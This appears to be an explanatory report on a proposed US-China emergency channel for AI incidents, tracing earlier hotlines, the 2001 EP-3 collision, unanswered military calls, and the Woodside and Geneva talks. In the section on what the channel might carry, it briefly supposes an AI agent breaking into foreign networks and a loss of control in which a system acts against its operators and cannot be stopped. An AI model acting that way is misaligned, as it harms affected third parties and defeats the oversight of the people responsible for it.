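# A US-China emergency channel for advanced AI, from the Woodside, Geneva and Peru talks to the agreements of 2026

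## What a crisis channel is and what one for AI would carry

A crisis channel, or hotline, is an agreed way for two governments to reach each other quickly in an emergency. The best-known one has linked Washington and Moscow since 1963. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a crisis channel for artificial intelligence, the AI incident channel, through which each could warn the other of a serious incident involving an AI model.

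The two governments announced it in nearly the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on the news site ChinaTechNews, quotes the phrase "AI incidents" from the Chinese text and "SI incidents" from the American one. SI is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI since that month. The term can mislead, because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a machine well beyond human ability, while official US texts now apply it to the whole field, including hardware. The "super intelligence (SI) chips" in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, are processors that data centers already run.

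Little else about the channel is public. As of 17 November, neither government had said who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These are large gaps because the channel needs both staff and procedures to be useful.

### The four parts of a channel

A crisis channel is like a telephone line between two families who share a house wall and are on poor terms. If a pipe bursts on one side at three in the morning and water soaks through the wall, that family can warn the other, provided somebody there wakes up and knows how to switch off the electricity. It helps if the families have agreed beforehand that water, smoke and gas justify a call at night and loud music does not, and that the caller should say where the leak is and what is already shut off. It also helps if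 they have called each other before, about a parcel or a fallen fence, because the family being woken is then more likely to answer and to believe that the pipe burst by accident.

A channel between governments has four parts: the equipment, the people who answer, the rules on when to call and what to say, and the habit of talking that makes a call credible.

Equipment is probably the smallest obstacle, because Washington and Beijing already have a presidential hotline and a military telephone link. Ruhl (2024) argued in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* that an AI line could be a new connection or simply an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing lines.

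Finding the right people is harder. Whoever answers has to judge whether a technical account is plausible and how serious the consequences will be if it is true. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists the lack of that expertise among the main faults of the existing lines. It is also unclear whom a duty officer should alert. In the United States, no institution is clearly responsible for evaluating AI models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In China, at least nine ministries, agencies and other bodies have a stake, but none has clear authority to judge the risks of the most advanced systems. At the Geneva talks in May 2024, the Americans were technical experts and the Chinese were political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch according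 to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

The rules have to set a threshold for notifications and a form of words for them. A notification is a message telling the other government that an incident has happened, with agreed minimum contents. Karson and Koh would count as an AI incident only a discrete event in which a system malfunctions, is hacked or misused, or behaves unexpectedly, and so endangers life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. A model whose performance slowly degrades would not qualify. The threshold has to be close to this one. If it is much lower, each side learns to ignore the other's calls, while a much higher one would mean that governments don't call about events that look like an attack from abroad.

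The habit of talking is the part of a crisis channel that governments most easily neglect. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) put it in their title, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. Habit matters because it can make messages more credible. A message that some damage was an accident proves little by itself, because a government that had done the damage on purpose could send the same one. It is more credible if it contains details that the receiver can check, and if earlier messages from the same desk, including embarrassing ones, turned out to be true. Karson and Koh therefore want regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep the channel in use. Ruhl points out that both governments would have to use it, and that China has ignored crisis lines before.

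### Dialogue, notification duty and treaty

A dialogue consists of scheduled talks between officials with an agenda, whereas an emergency channel is for events that nobody can schedule. The September agreement provided for both, and *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on the subject for Washington, expected its members to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

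The emergency line and the standing dialogue are separate but depend on each other, because officials need somewhere calm to write the rules for the line. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing dialogue with four jobs: writing these rules, agreeing on definitions, exchanging information routinely, and reviewing incidents after they end. Experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments can also draft such rules in meetings known as Track II dialogue, but they cannot commit anyone to them.

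A notification duty is a promise to send a warning in certain cases, while a hotline only provides the means to talk. Washington and Moscow already had a hotline when they undertook, in the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, to tell each other about nuclear accidents and some planned missile launches. Nothing published so far suggests that the AI incident channel comes with such a duty. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), a summary of Bessent's 10 November speech, the channel is meant to ensure that either nation "can promptly alert the other" to serious incidents involving its models. "Can" is weaker than "must", though a summary of a speech is thin evidence for what the negotiators wrote down.

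A treaty goes further, since it binds states in international law. An arms control treaty also limits what they may build or deploy, usually with some means of checking compliance. The US-China arrangements do none of this. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that they restrain neither country's AI development, do not change the balance of power and provide for no enforcement or verification. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, which are steps, often voluntary and unverified, that make a rival's intentions easier to read. Joining therefore commits both governments to little, and either could leave a call unanswered without breaking a promise.

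The Americans left export controls, the most contentious subject, out of their proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). These are the US rules that limit the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Washington bans the sale of its best AI chips to keep its lead, as Tang explains in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). It is therefore working to hold back China's AI industry while the two governments build a warning line. The most advanced US AI chip that Chinese buyers can get is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and they need a license for it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In November 2026, days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules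 again to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in third countries.

### Blame under time pressure

The main reason to want a channel is the risk of misattribution, which means blaming a government for an accident, something an AI system did without instructions, or the work of a third party. Suppose a power grid fails in one country and the traces lead to computers in the other. Investigators may need weeks to establish who was responsible, but ministers may have only hours to decide whether to retaliate, so they will have to guess. If they guess wrong and retaliate, the other government, knowing it did nothing, will see an unprovoked attack and have even less time to decide how to respond.

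AI makes this worse in two ways. A system that acts in ways its operators did not intend produces events that look hostile but that no official ordered, so it is a mistake to read them as policy. AI in military systems could also speed up fighting until people can no longer follow it. Ruhl reports that some Western experts call this prospect "hyperwar". A prompt warning helps because it gives ministers an innocent explanation while they are still guessing at the cause, and gives their experts a specific claim to test.

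Both governments have acknowledged the danger in general terms. Bessent said the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A 2021 Chinese position paper, which Lonergan quotes, lists strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts among the risks of military AI. It is hard to measure how much a hotline reduces such risks because, as Ruhl observes, most crisis calls are secret and nobody can see how the same crisis would have gone without the hotline.

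### What the channel might carry

Proposals for an AI line mostly concern four kinds of event. An autonomous weapon might malfunction near the other side's forces, such as a drone that loses contact with its swarm over the South China Sea, and its owner would want to say at once that nobody had ordered its actions. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks on computers by itself, might break into foreign systems, and the victim could easily mistake the intrusion for espionage or sabotage by a state. A developer might suffer a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot promptly stop it. Or a third party, such as a criminal or terrorist group, might misuse a model it had stolen or downloaded. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that there are cases of misuse that neither government can contain alone.

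These events differ in who finds out first, which affects how a channel should be designed. A military usually knows when it has lost contact with its own drone. The victim of a break-in may notice it before the country where the agent is running does. Loss of control would probably come to light inside a private company, whose government can pass on a warning only if the company has told it. Karson and Koh concede that domestic rules for reporting AI incidents are still underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start work on the channel anyway because they expect the risks to grow faster than the rules. Misuse by outsiders also raises a question of scope, because Bessent spoke of incidents involving a nation's own models, and a terrorist group might use one built elsewhere. Under Karson and Koh's scheme, other mechanisms would handle deliberate attacks that a victim has clearly traced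 to a state.

The model in the worst of these cases would probably be a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time, such as Mythos, from the American company Anthropic. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that alarm in both capitals over Mythos's debut prompted talk of an emergency line before the Beijing summit of May 2026. The definition of a frontier model changes as the technology advances, which makes it awkward to write into an agreement. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the two sides to try to settle what counts as a frontier model when they met, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

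Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would be an even worse basis for a rule. The term means a model able to do any intellectual task a person can, and there is no agreed test for it. Two governments could argue for months about whether a system qualified, even if the damage it had done was obvious immediately. AGI matters here mainly because of the race framing, the view that the first country to reach a decisive level of AI wins a lasting advantage, so speed matters more than cooperation. President Donald Trump has expressed the general idea as "whoever wins AI wins." Many who hold this view treat AGI as the point at which the race is won.

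The most serious errors would involve nuclear command and control. This is the system of people, sensors, computers and links that warns of attack, supports decisions and carries orders to nuclear forces. Even if AI software only sorted the sensor data and had no power to launch weapons, its mistake might reach a president as a false warning. Human control is the requirement that a person, not a machine, makes a given decision. The US-China agreement of 2024 applied it to the use of nuclear weapons, and the agreement of November 2026, by Bessent's account, applied it to military decisions more widely.

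### Six meetings, 2023 to 2026

Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* dates the decision to start the current government dialogue to May 2026, but the subject had reached the two countries' leaders well before then.

- **November 2023, Woodside, California:** Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree that their governments will hold talks on AI.
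- **May 2024, Geneva:** US and Chinese officials hold one round of those talks.
- **November 2024, Peru:** Biden and Xi agree that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **May 2026, Beijing:** Trump and Xi agree to launch a government dialogue on AI.
- **September 2026, Washington:** Trump and Xi agree to set up the AI incident channel.
- **November 2026, Shenzhen:** Trump and Xi agree, according to Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

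## The US-China emergency lines that already exist

People who propose an AI line usually start from the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the two governments came close to nuclear war, messages between them took hours to arrive, according to The National Interest's *Hotline Diplomacy is No Cold War Relic*. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, relied on a runner to carry his telegrams to the telegraph office. Ruhl quotes Dobrynin's recollection that the embassy could only pray the runner would not stop to chat with a girl on the way.

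The new line carried text rather than voice. Officials typed messages on teleprinters, and translators at the other end worked from paper. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) notes that text gave each side time to read carefully before responding. Text also left a written record and could not be misheard.

The line had its first serious use in June 1967, during the Six Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbors. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first message on the first day of the war. Three days later Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, in what Israel called a mistake, and President Lyndon Johnson sent carrier aircraft toward it. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that the planes were going only to investigate, so Soviet commanders who saw them on radar did not have to guess their purpose. An AI line would similarly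 have to let each government explain an alarming action before the other had to guess the reason for it.

A leaders' hotline is poorly suited to routine messages, so in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to add Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital. Their staff work around the clock and exchange the notifications that treaties require, including those of missile launches. The messages follow a fixed format, with fields such as the date, place and type of missile, so the receiving officer can read them quickly and file them without asking a minister. The United States and China have not built centers of this kind.

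### The lines between Washington and Beijing

The oldest US-China line connects the two presidents. The two countries began negotiating it after the 1996 confrontation in the Taiwan Strait, and their foreign ministers announced it in April 1998. President Bill Clinton said it would make it easier "to confer at a moment's notice", according to Pacific Forum (2022), a research institute in Hawaii. The leaders can use it to discuss any subject, but a call succeeds only if the other leader chooses to take it.

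The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, signed in January 1998, often appears in lists of US-China crisis mechanisms. It contains no emergency line, but it sets up a dialogue that is useful for writing rules. The full text is in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998). The agreement provides for an annual meeting of two or three days, led by an admiral or general from each side, with working groups to study particular topics. Suggested subjects include search and rescue, communication between ships that meet at sea, and avoiding accidents. The two sides can also agree to special meetings through their attachés or ministries.

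The US and Chinese militaries have the Defense Telephone Link for emergencies. It connects the Pentagon to China's Ministry of National Defense. According to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*, the Pentagon announced the agreement on the link on 29 February 2008, after years of talks and a direct appeal from President George W. Bush to President Hu Jintao the previous September. The two ends are unequal because the Chinese ministry mainly manages relations with foreign militaries and does not control the People's Liberation Army (PLA), as the Jamestown Foundation's *Establishment of U.S.-China Military Hotline a Growing Possibility* explains. The Central Military Commission, which China's top leader chairs, commands the PLA.

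Under a crisis notification annex, whose text the University of Southern California (USC) has published, the side that wants a call on the link sends a written proposal with the names and ranks of both speakers, the reason, a preferred time and an alternative. It should give 48 hours' notice. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours, "positively or negatively", and both should try to complete the call within 48 hours of the proposal. In a crisis, either side may ask for a call without notice, and a different or more junior officer may stand in for one who is unavailable. The procedure is voluntary, so either side may refuse a call.

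The existing line closest in subject to an AI channel deals with cybercrime. In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi agreed on a ministerial dialogue about it, with a hotline for requests that had run into trouble. US homeland security and justice officials led the American side, and Chinese police, state security and internet officials took part. Freeman and McFarland date the hotline to 2016 and describe no crisis in which either government used it, so it is unknown whether it would help during a fast-moving intrusion. An earlier attempt at cyber talks is discouraging, since China suspended its part in a joint working group in 2014 after US prosecutors indicted hackers with alleged ties to the PLA.

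There is also a "space hotline" for avoiding satellite collisions. The Washington Times (2020), which mentions it, reports that Americans have distrusted crisis lines too, with some US military and intelligence officials fearing that new ones with China could be used for deception.

### The collision of April 2001

The presidential line was barely a year old when NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in May 1999. Clinton called, but President Jiang Zemin refused to speak to him for several days and suspended military contacts, according to Freeman and McFarland.

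The next test came on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died. The American crew of 24 made an emergency landing at a military airfield on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the PLA detained them.

The US ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, tried to reach the foreign ministry that morning. "They weren't accepting any phone calls from us at that time," he recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026). In ADST's oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), Darryl Johnson, then a senior State Department official for East Asia, explains that the ministry apparently had no equivalent of the State Department's 24-hour operations center. He later heard that most of the leadership had been out of town planting trees for Arbor Day.

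Accounts of the delay differ. Johnson puts the first meeting at 7 pm, almost 12 hours after the collision, while Prueher remembers an urgent summons at about nine. Pacific Forum says calls went unanswered for 24 hours. The presidents did not speak either. Pacific Forum says nobody used their hotline, but an expert quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* says Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang. Both can be true if Bush's staff tried other routes.

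Decisions came slowly even after the two sides were in contact. The foreign ministry promised that US officials could see the crew on the second day, but the PLA kept them waiting until late on 3 April. Johnson concluded that the foreign ministry's commitments did not necessarily bind the defense ministry. The process "virtually stopped" when Jiang left for a tour of Latin America. A former foreign minister traveling with Jiang was not available to take a call from Secretary of State Colin Powell. Prueher got messages to Jiang through two acquaintances close to the Chinese president, one of whom headed a state bank.

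The two sides argued over blame for two days. Beijing said the American plane had rammed the fighter, and Prueher, a former naval aviator, answered that a slow propeller plane could hardly ram a jet. Ken Lieberthal, a visiting China scholar, told Prueher that Beijing would never admit fault. With Powell's consent, Prueher dropped the question and called the event simply a collision. The Americans then signed a letter saying they were sorry for the pilot's death and sorry that the base had not received their distress call. The crew went home after 11 days.

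A better telephone line probably would not have shortened those 11 days by much. Washington could have learned on the first morning whether the crew was safe, and Beijing could have learned that the Americans regarded the collision as an accident. But resolving the incident still depended on Jiang's personal approval and on the wording of something close to an apology.

### Unanswered calls, 2009 to 2023

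The Defense Telephone Link did not guarantee quick contact between the two militaries during an incident. In March 2009, a year after the two countries agreed to set it up, Chinese vessels surrounded a US surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon* (2023) quotes Kristen Gunness, a former Pentagon adviser: "No one answered. It just rang." The two militaries spoke roughly 24 hours later. In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone. It acknowledged radio messages asking for the drone's return but then ignored them, and neither side appears to have used the link.

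The hotline did work in the fall of 2020. US officials learned that the PLA feared an American attack before the presidential election, and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the line to assure his Chinese counterpart that none was coming. Freeman and McFarland partly credit this success to participants in unofficial (Track II) talks, who had told the Pentagon about China's fears.

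In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Both Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach their Chinese counterparts and failed. On 5 August Beijing canceled talks between theater commanders, the annual defense policy talks and the maritime consultation meetings, and suspended several civilian dialogues, including one on climate. The telephone link remained in place, but the two militaries were supposed to review its use every year at the defense policy talks, so canceling those talks also meant losing the occasion to discuss why calls went unanswered.

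On 4 February 2023, a US fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US government said the balloon was spying, and the Chinese government said it was a civilian weather balloon. Within hours, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked over the crisis line to speak to the Chinese defense minister, Wei Fenghe, who declined. China's defense ministry confirmed the refusal days later, saying the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for an exchange. Unlike in 2009, the request evidently got through and someone with authority chose to refuse it.

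Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts only in November 2023, when they met at Woodside and also agreed to talks on AI. They agreed to resume high-level military communication, the defense policy talks, the maritime meetings and calls between theater commanders. The two countries' top officers spoke by video the next month. Some of these contacts had been suspended for 15 months over a visit that the US military had not arranged.

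### Why Beijing does not answer

Chinese objections start with the argument that a reliable hotline makes risky American behavior safer for the Americans and so encourages more of it, like a seatbelt for somebody who speeds. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, added in 2023 that talking about safety near China's coast can look to Chinese leaders like accepting that US forces belong there. Tang Jiaxuan, China's foreign minister at the time of the 2001 collision, wrote in a memoir that it had "a certain inevitability" because American reconnaissance flights had grown more frequent and come closer despite repeated protests.

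The United States replies that the flights are lawful and that, whoever is right about the law, the immediate danger comes from misjudgments between pilots or commanders. It is not a party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and it rejects China's position that a coastal state may refuse military activities in the zone up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. The seatbelt argument's own evidence weakens it. Tang complained that the reconnaissance had never stopped since the founding of the People's Republic, half a century before the first hotline, so the Americans were evidently willing to fly without one.

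Silence can also be useful in bargaining. RSIS cites a 2020 PLA strategy text, *Science of Military Strategy*, which suggests using an unavoidable crisis for political ends. Answering a call early may seem like giving in. Freeman and McFarland find the same idea in Chinese writing on the "effective control" of crises, which can include deliberate escalation. Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for Asia, told the Senate in February 2023 that Beijing opened and closed channels to show pleasure or displeasure, and called the difficulty of reaching the PLA "really dangerous".

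The United States has a worse record of keeping military contacts open than Ratner's complaint implies. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* describes repeated Chinese suspensions, for example after arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010, and how Beijing exploited the timing of each resumption. It also records that Washington cut off military contacts after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989 and restricted them again after the 2001 collision. Some critics in the debate it surveys thought that American eagerness for contact gave the PLA leverage. If so, each anxious request for a hotline lets Beijing demand more in return for answering.

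Another reason is that Chinese officers often lack the authority to talk. Information in the Chinese system flows mainly downward, and an official who dealt directly with a foreign government could be accused of being under foreign influence. Officials don't want to speak before the leadership has settled on a position, which can take days. David Sedney, who negotiated the military line for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. When the Americans raised anything sensitive, he said, the staff promised to check with their leaders, but no answer came.

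This explanation fits most of the record, including the long Sunday in 2001, and better procedures could partly fix the problem. It doesn't fit February 2023, when China's defense minister refused a call and the ministry gave a political reason. Changing office hours also wouldn't address two Chinese objections to crisis lines. Beijing tends to regard the lines as a distraction from the "root cause" of instability, by which it means Washington's failure to respect China's political system and core interests. Peking University's Hu Bo adds that the weaker military power cannot safely be as open as the stronger one.

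### The military memorandum of 2026

US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in November 2025 that the two militaries would set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate". Freeman and McFarland called such announcements a ritual. The next such announcement came at the Washington summit of September 2026, alongside the AI incident channel. Wu reported that both governments pledged to speed up work on military crisis communications. The Chinese text, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is more specific, stating that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

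Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, a civilian in charge of China policy at the Pentagon, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's office for international military cooperation led the Chinese side. They discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The meeting is supposedly annual, but Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) counts it as only the fourth for a group that Freeman and McFarland date to 2020.

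The memorandum has moved slowly, possibly because of disagreements within the US administration. That explanation comes from Церковный (2026), *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, a Russian summary of South China Morning Post reporting based on anonymous sources. According to the summary, the negotiators hoped for a result before the Shenzhen summit. By 20 November neither government had announced a signature.

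Routine meetings, which the two sides handle well when politics are calm, did go ahead. The maritime consultation group met in Hawaii in late May (Jiang, *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication*, 2026) and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where the two sides reviewed a year of applying their rules for encounters at sea and in the air and chose topics for 2027 (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026).

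### What the record predicts for an AI line

An AI line would probably pass its test calls and carry routine notices, but it would be less dependable in an emergency. The first substantive reply took about half a day in 2001 and a full day in 2009, and in 2023 none came. Those delays were bearable because the aircraft was parked and the balloon had fallen, so waiting did not make the situation worse. An AI agent breaking into computer networks might do most of its damage before the Chinese leadership agreed on a reply.

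Timing may matter as much as content. In 2020 the Chinese side feared an attack that had not happened, and it accepted a call that could reassure it. In 1999 the bombs had already fallen, and Jiang would not listen even to an American president's explanation that the bombing was an accident. This suggests that a warning before any damage is more likely to be heard than an explanation afterwards, although one success is limited evidence. It would favor a low threshold for notifications, so that a government calls when a developer in its country loses control of a model, rather than after the model has harmed somebody abroad.

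Beijing would also probably suspend the line, or at least the talks that support it, in a quarrel over something else. Keeping the line separate from military channels would offer only limited protection, since Beijing suspended climate talks as well as military ones in August 2022. Silence would be harder to interpret than it was in 2001, when both governments knew whose aircraft had collided. If the victim of an AI intrusion calls and nobody answers, it may take the silence as a sign of guilt, in which case the line would have made misattribution more likely.

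The public record probably makes these lines look worse than they are, because it comes largely from American officials, who have reason to publicize a snub, and because successful calls tend to stay secret. None of these crises led to war. But the same failure has recurred over more than two decades, under three Chinese leaders, and new equipment did not fix it.

Freeman and McFarland favor one modest remedy they take from Ruhl, a text line on which the receiver can acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior officer could then confirm that a warning had arrived and leave the answer to the leadership. The AI incident channel's usefulness in its first emergency may depend on whether the duty officer in Beijing is allowed to acknowledge a message without first getting permission.

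## The Woodside summit of 2023 and the Geneva talks of 2024

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at Filoli, an estate in Woodside, California. They restored military contacts and agreed that their officials would hold talks on AI, a much smaller step on AI than the South China Morning Post's coverage that week had given readers reason to expect.

### The pledge that did not appear

On the Saturday before the summit, Patrick, Magnier and Wang reported in the newspaper article *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* that the presidents were "poised to pledge a ban" on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. They cited two unnamed sources.

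Analysts of US-China relations were skeptical. Bishop (2023), in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, "would be shocked if they go so far as a pledge" and had heard only of a possible working group. Bishop also expected Beijing to use such a group "to complain about tech controls", according to Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023). The Chinese delegation complained about those controls in Geneva six months later.

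A ban on AI in weapons was always unlikely. Both countries had used autonomous drones for some time, and Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution told Semafor that they were unlikely to hold back from using AI to steer them. The two countries also defined autonomous weapons differently. Beijing counts a weapon as autonomous only if it runs without any human oversight and cannot be shut off, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023). China can therefore support a ban that would exempt nearly every weapon a military might want to build.

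The United States had recently had difficulty with the nuclear half, though it looked easier and one former US official said even "the craziest dictator" could probably agree to it. In February 2023 the State Department published a declaration on military AI for other countries to join, which included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but then deleted that commitment. Two days before the summit, Bonnie Jenkins, the department's ambassador-at-large for arms control, explained that it had not wanted the sentence to become "a stumbling block" for other states.

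The newspaper's two sources may have been right about nuclear weapons but early. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser throughout, wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the presidents' statement on human control, made in Peru in November 2024, took more than a year to negotiate. If he is right, officials were already working on it when the presidents met at Woodside.

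### What each side said it had agreed

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, which says the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to "improve AI safety through U.S.-China government talks". The sentence sets no date or agenda, and the readout doesn't mention nuclear command or autonomous weapons. Biden added little at a press conference that evening, where he said the two countries would "get our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023).

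The Chinese account mentions AI more often but gives less detail about the purpose of the talks. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists AI as a field for cooperation, beside climate change in one place and counternarcotics in another. The words "risk" and "safety" never appear next to it. The ministry includes "China-U.S. government talks on AI" among the results without further detail. In the same text, Xi tells Biden that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests", and that stifling China's technological progress is a way of containing the country.

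The Carnegie Endowment called the AI result "modest" at the time and noted that the Chinese wording was vaguer. The White House had told the American public that the talks would be about the dangers of AI, while the Chinese foreign ministry had promised talks about AI, which Beijing understands to include restrictions on who may buy the chips. This difference mattered later because each government could go to Geneva believing that it was carrying out what the presidents had agreed.

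Neither account mentions an emergency line. The claim that Xi favored one comes from the Los Angeles Times. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, as serious at Woodside in their conviction that the two capitals needed a channel, which the newspaper calls "a red phone for AI in case of emergencies". Sullivan, whom the newspaper interviewed, said only that both men seemed to understand that the technology required some form of cooperation. He said they had "a conviction on that and authorized it", but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process.

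This supports the view that Xi approved talks on AI, but it is weak evidence that he approved an AI hotline, particularly since no Chinese official has publicly confirmed that he did. The presidents did reach a general understanding about phone calls at Woodside, but it did not mention AI. Biden told reporters that he had agreed to Xi's suggestion that if either had a concern about anything between the two countries, they should call, "and we'll take the call".

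### What each side came to Geneva to discuss

The two governments took six months to arrange a meeting. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang Yi agreed to it in Beijing in April 2024, according to *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, a Reuters report by Martina and Hunnicutt from the eve of the talks.

American officials who briefed the press that week tried to lower expectations. They wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced AI, how each country was dealing with them at home, and the role of international governance. They did not want a joint statement, and they ruled out any technical collaboration. "Our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation," one of them said, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024). Those policies included the export controls on chips.

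One of the officials also told Reuters that China was quickly putting AI to use in its civilian, military and security sectors, and that this often undermined the security of the United States and its allies. The State Department had been pressing China and Russia to match the American declaration that only humans would decide on the use of nuclear weapons, but the officials would not say whether this would be a priority in Geneva.

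Beijing announced three agenda items. Two of them, the technological risks of AI and its global governance, overlapped with the American list. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) lists the third as "other issues of respective concern", which left the Chinese side free to raise any subject, including the one Washington had just declared closed.

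### The two delegations

The talks took place on 14 May 2024. Two officials led the American side: Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Zhuang, Han and Sim, in *China-US artificial intelligence talks ‘deep, professional and constructive’*, give the same names and offices as the two governments.

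Chhabra and Center brought colleagues from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls. Yang's delegation included officials from the ministries of science and of industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office, according to the Chinese readout, as translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology and geopolitics.

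Later accounts, including Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) and one from Brookings, describe a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats. The official lists show a less sharp contrast, since three of the Chinese bodies deal with technology every day and both American leaders held policy jobs. Neither government's readout names anyone below the leaders, so outsiders cannot tell how many people on either side could have discussed how a model might escape its developer's control.

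The mismatch is clearer between the delegation leaders. Washington sent officials responsible for technology, while Beijing sent Yang, who was responsible for relations with the United States. Geopolitechs inferred that China saw the meeting mainly as part of US-China relations, much like the climate talks, and AI safety as secondary. If so, it was natural for Yang to raise China's main grievance about AI, because Yang's job was to manage grievances with Washington.

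Neither list includes a defense ministry. The officials present could discuss military AI, but they could hardly have agreed on what to do if one side's drone malfunctioned near the other side's ships.

### Seven hours in a hotel

The Japan Times (2024) gave a fairly warm account nine days after the Geneva talks. It reported that about nine officials from each side had met for seven hours in a hotel, and that both delegations had stressed a shared wish to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war triggered by a computer.

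Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a bleaker account two years later. They said the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese dismissed concern about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, a 2026 article that relies on people familiar with the talks, reports that the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety at all until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips.

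The Chinese delegates probably agreed about the danger of a machine starting a nuclear war, thought loss of control too remote to spend much time on, and kept returning to chips. An outright refusal to discuss risk is less likely, because the talks lasted seven hours and both governments recorded an exchange of views on the subject. The later recollection of high hopes is also hard to reconcile with that week's briefings, in which American officials promised almost nothing. They may have hoped for more than they said, or their disappointment may have grown over the following two years. Nobody from the Chinese delegation has given a comparable account of the day, so the published story relies mainly on American accounts.

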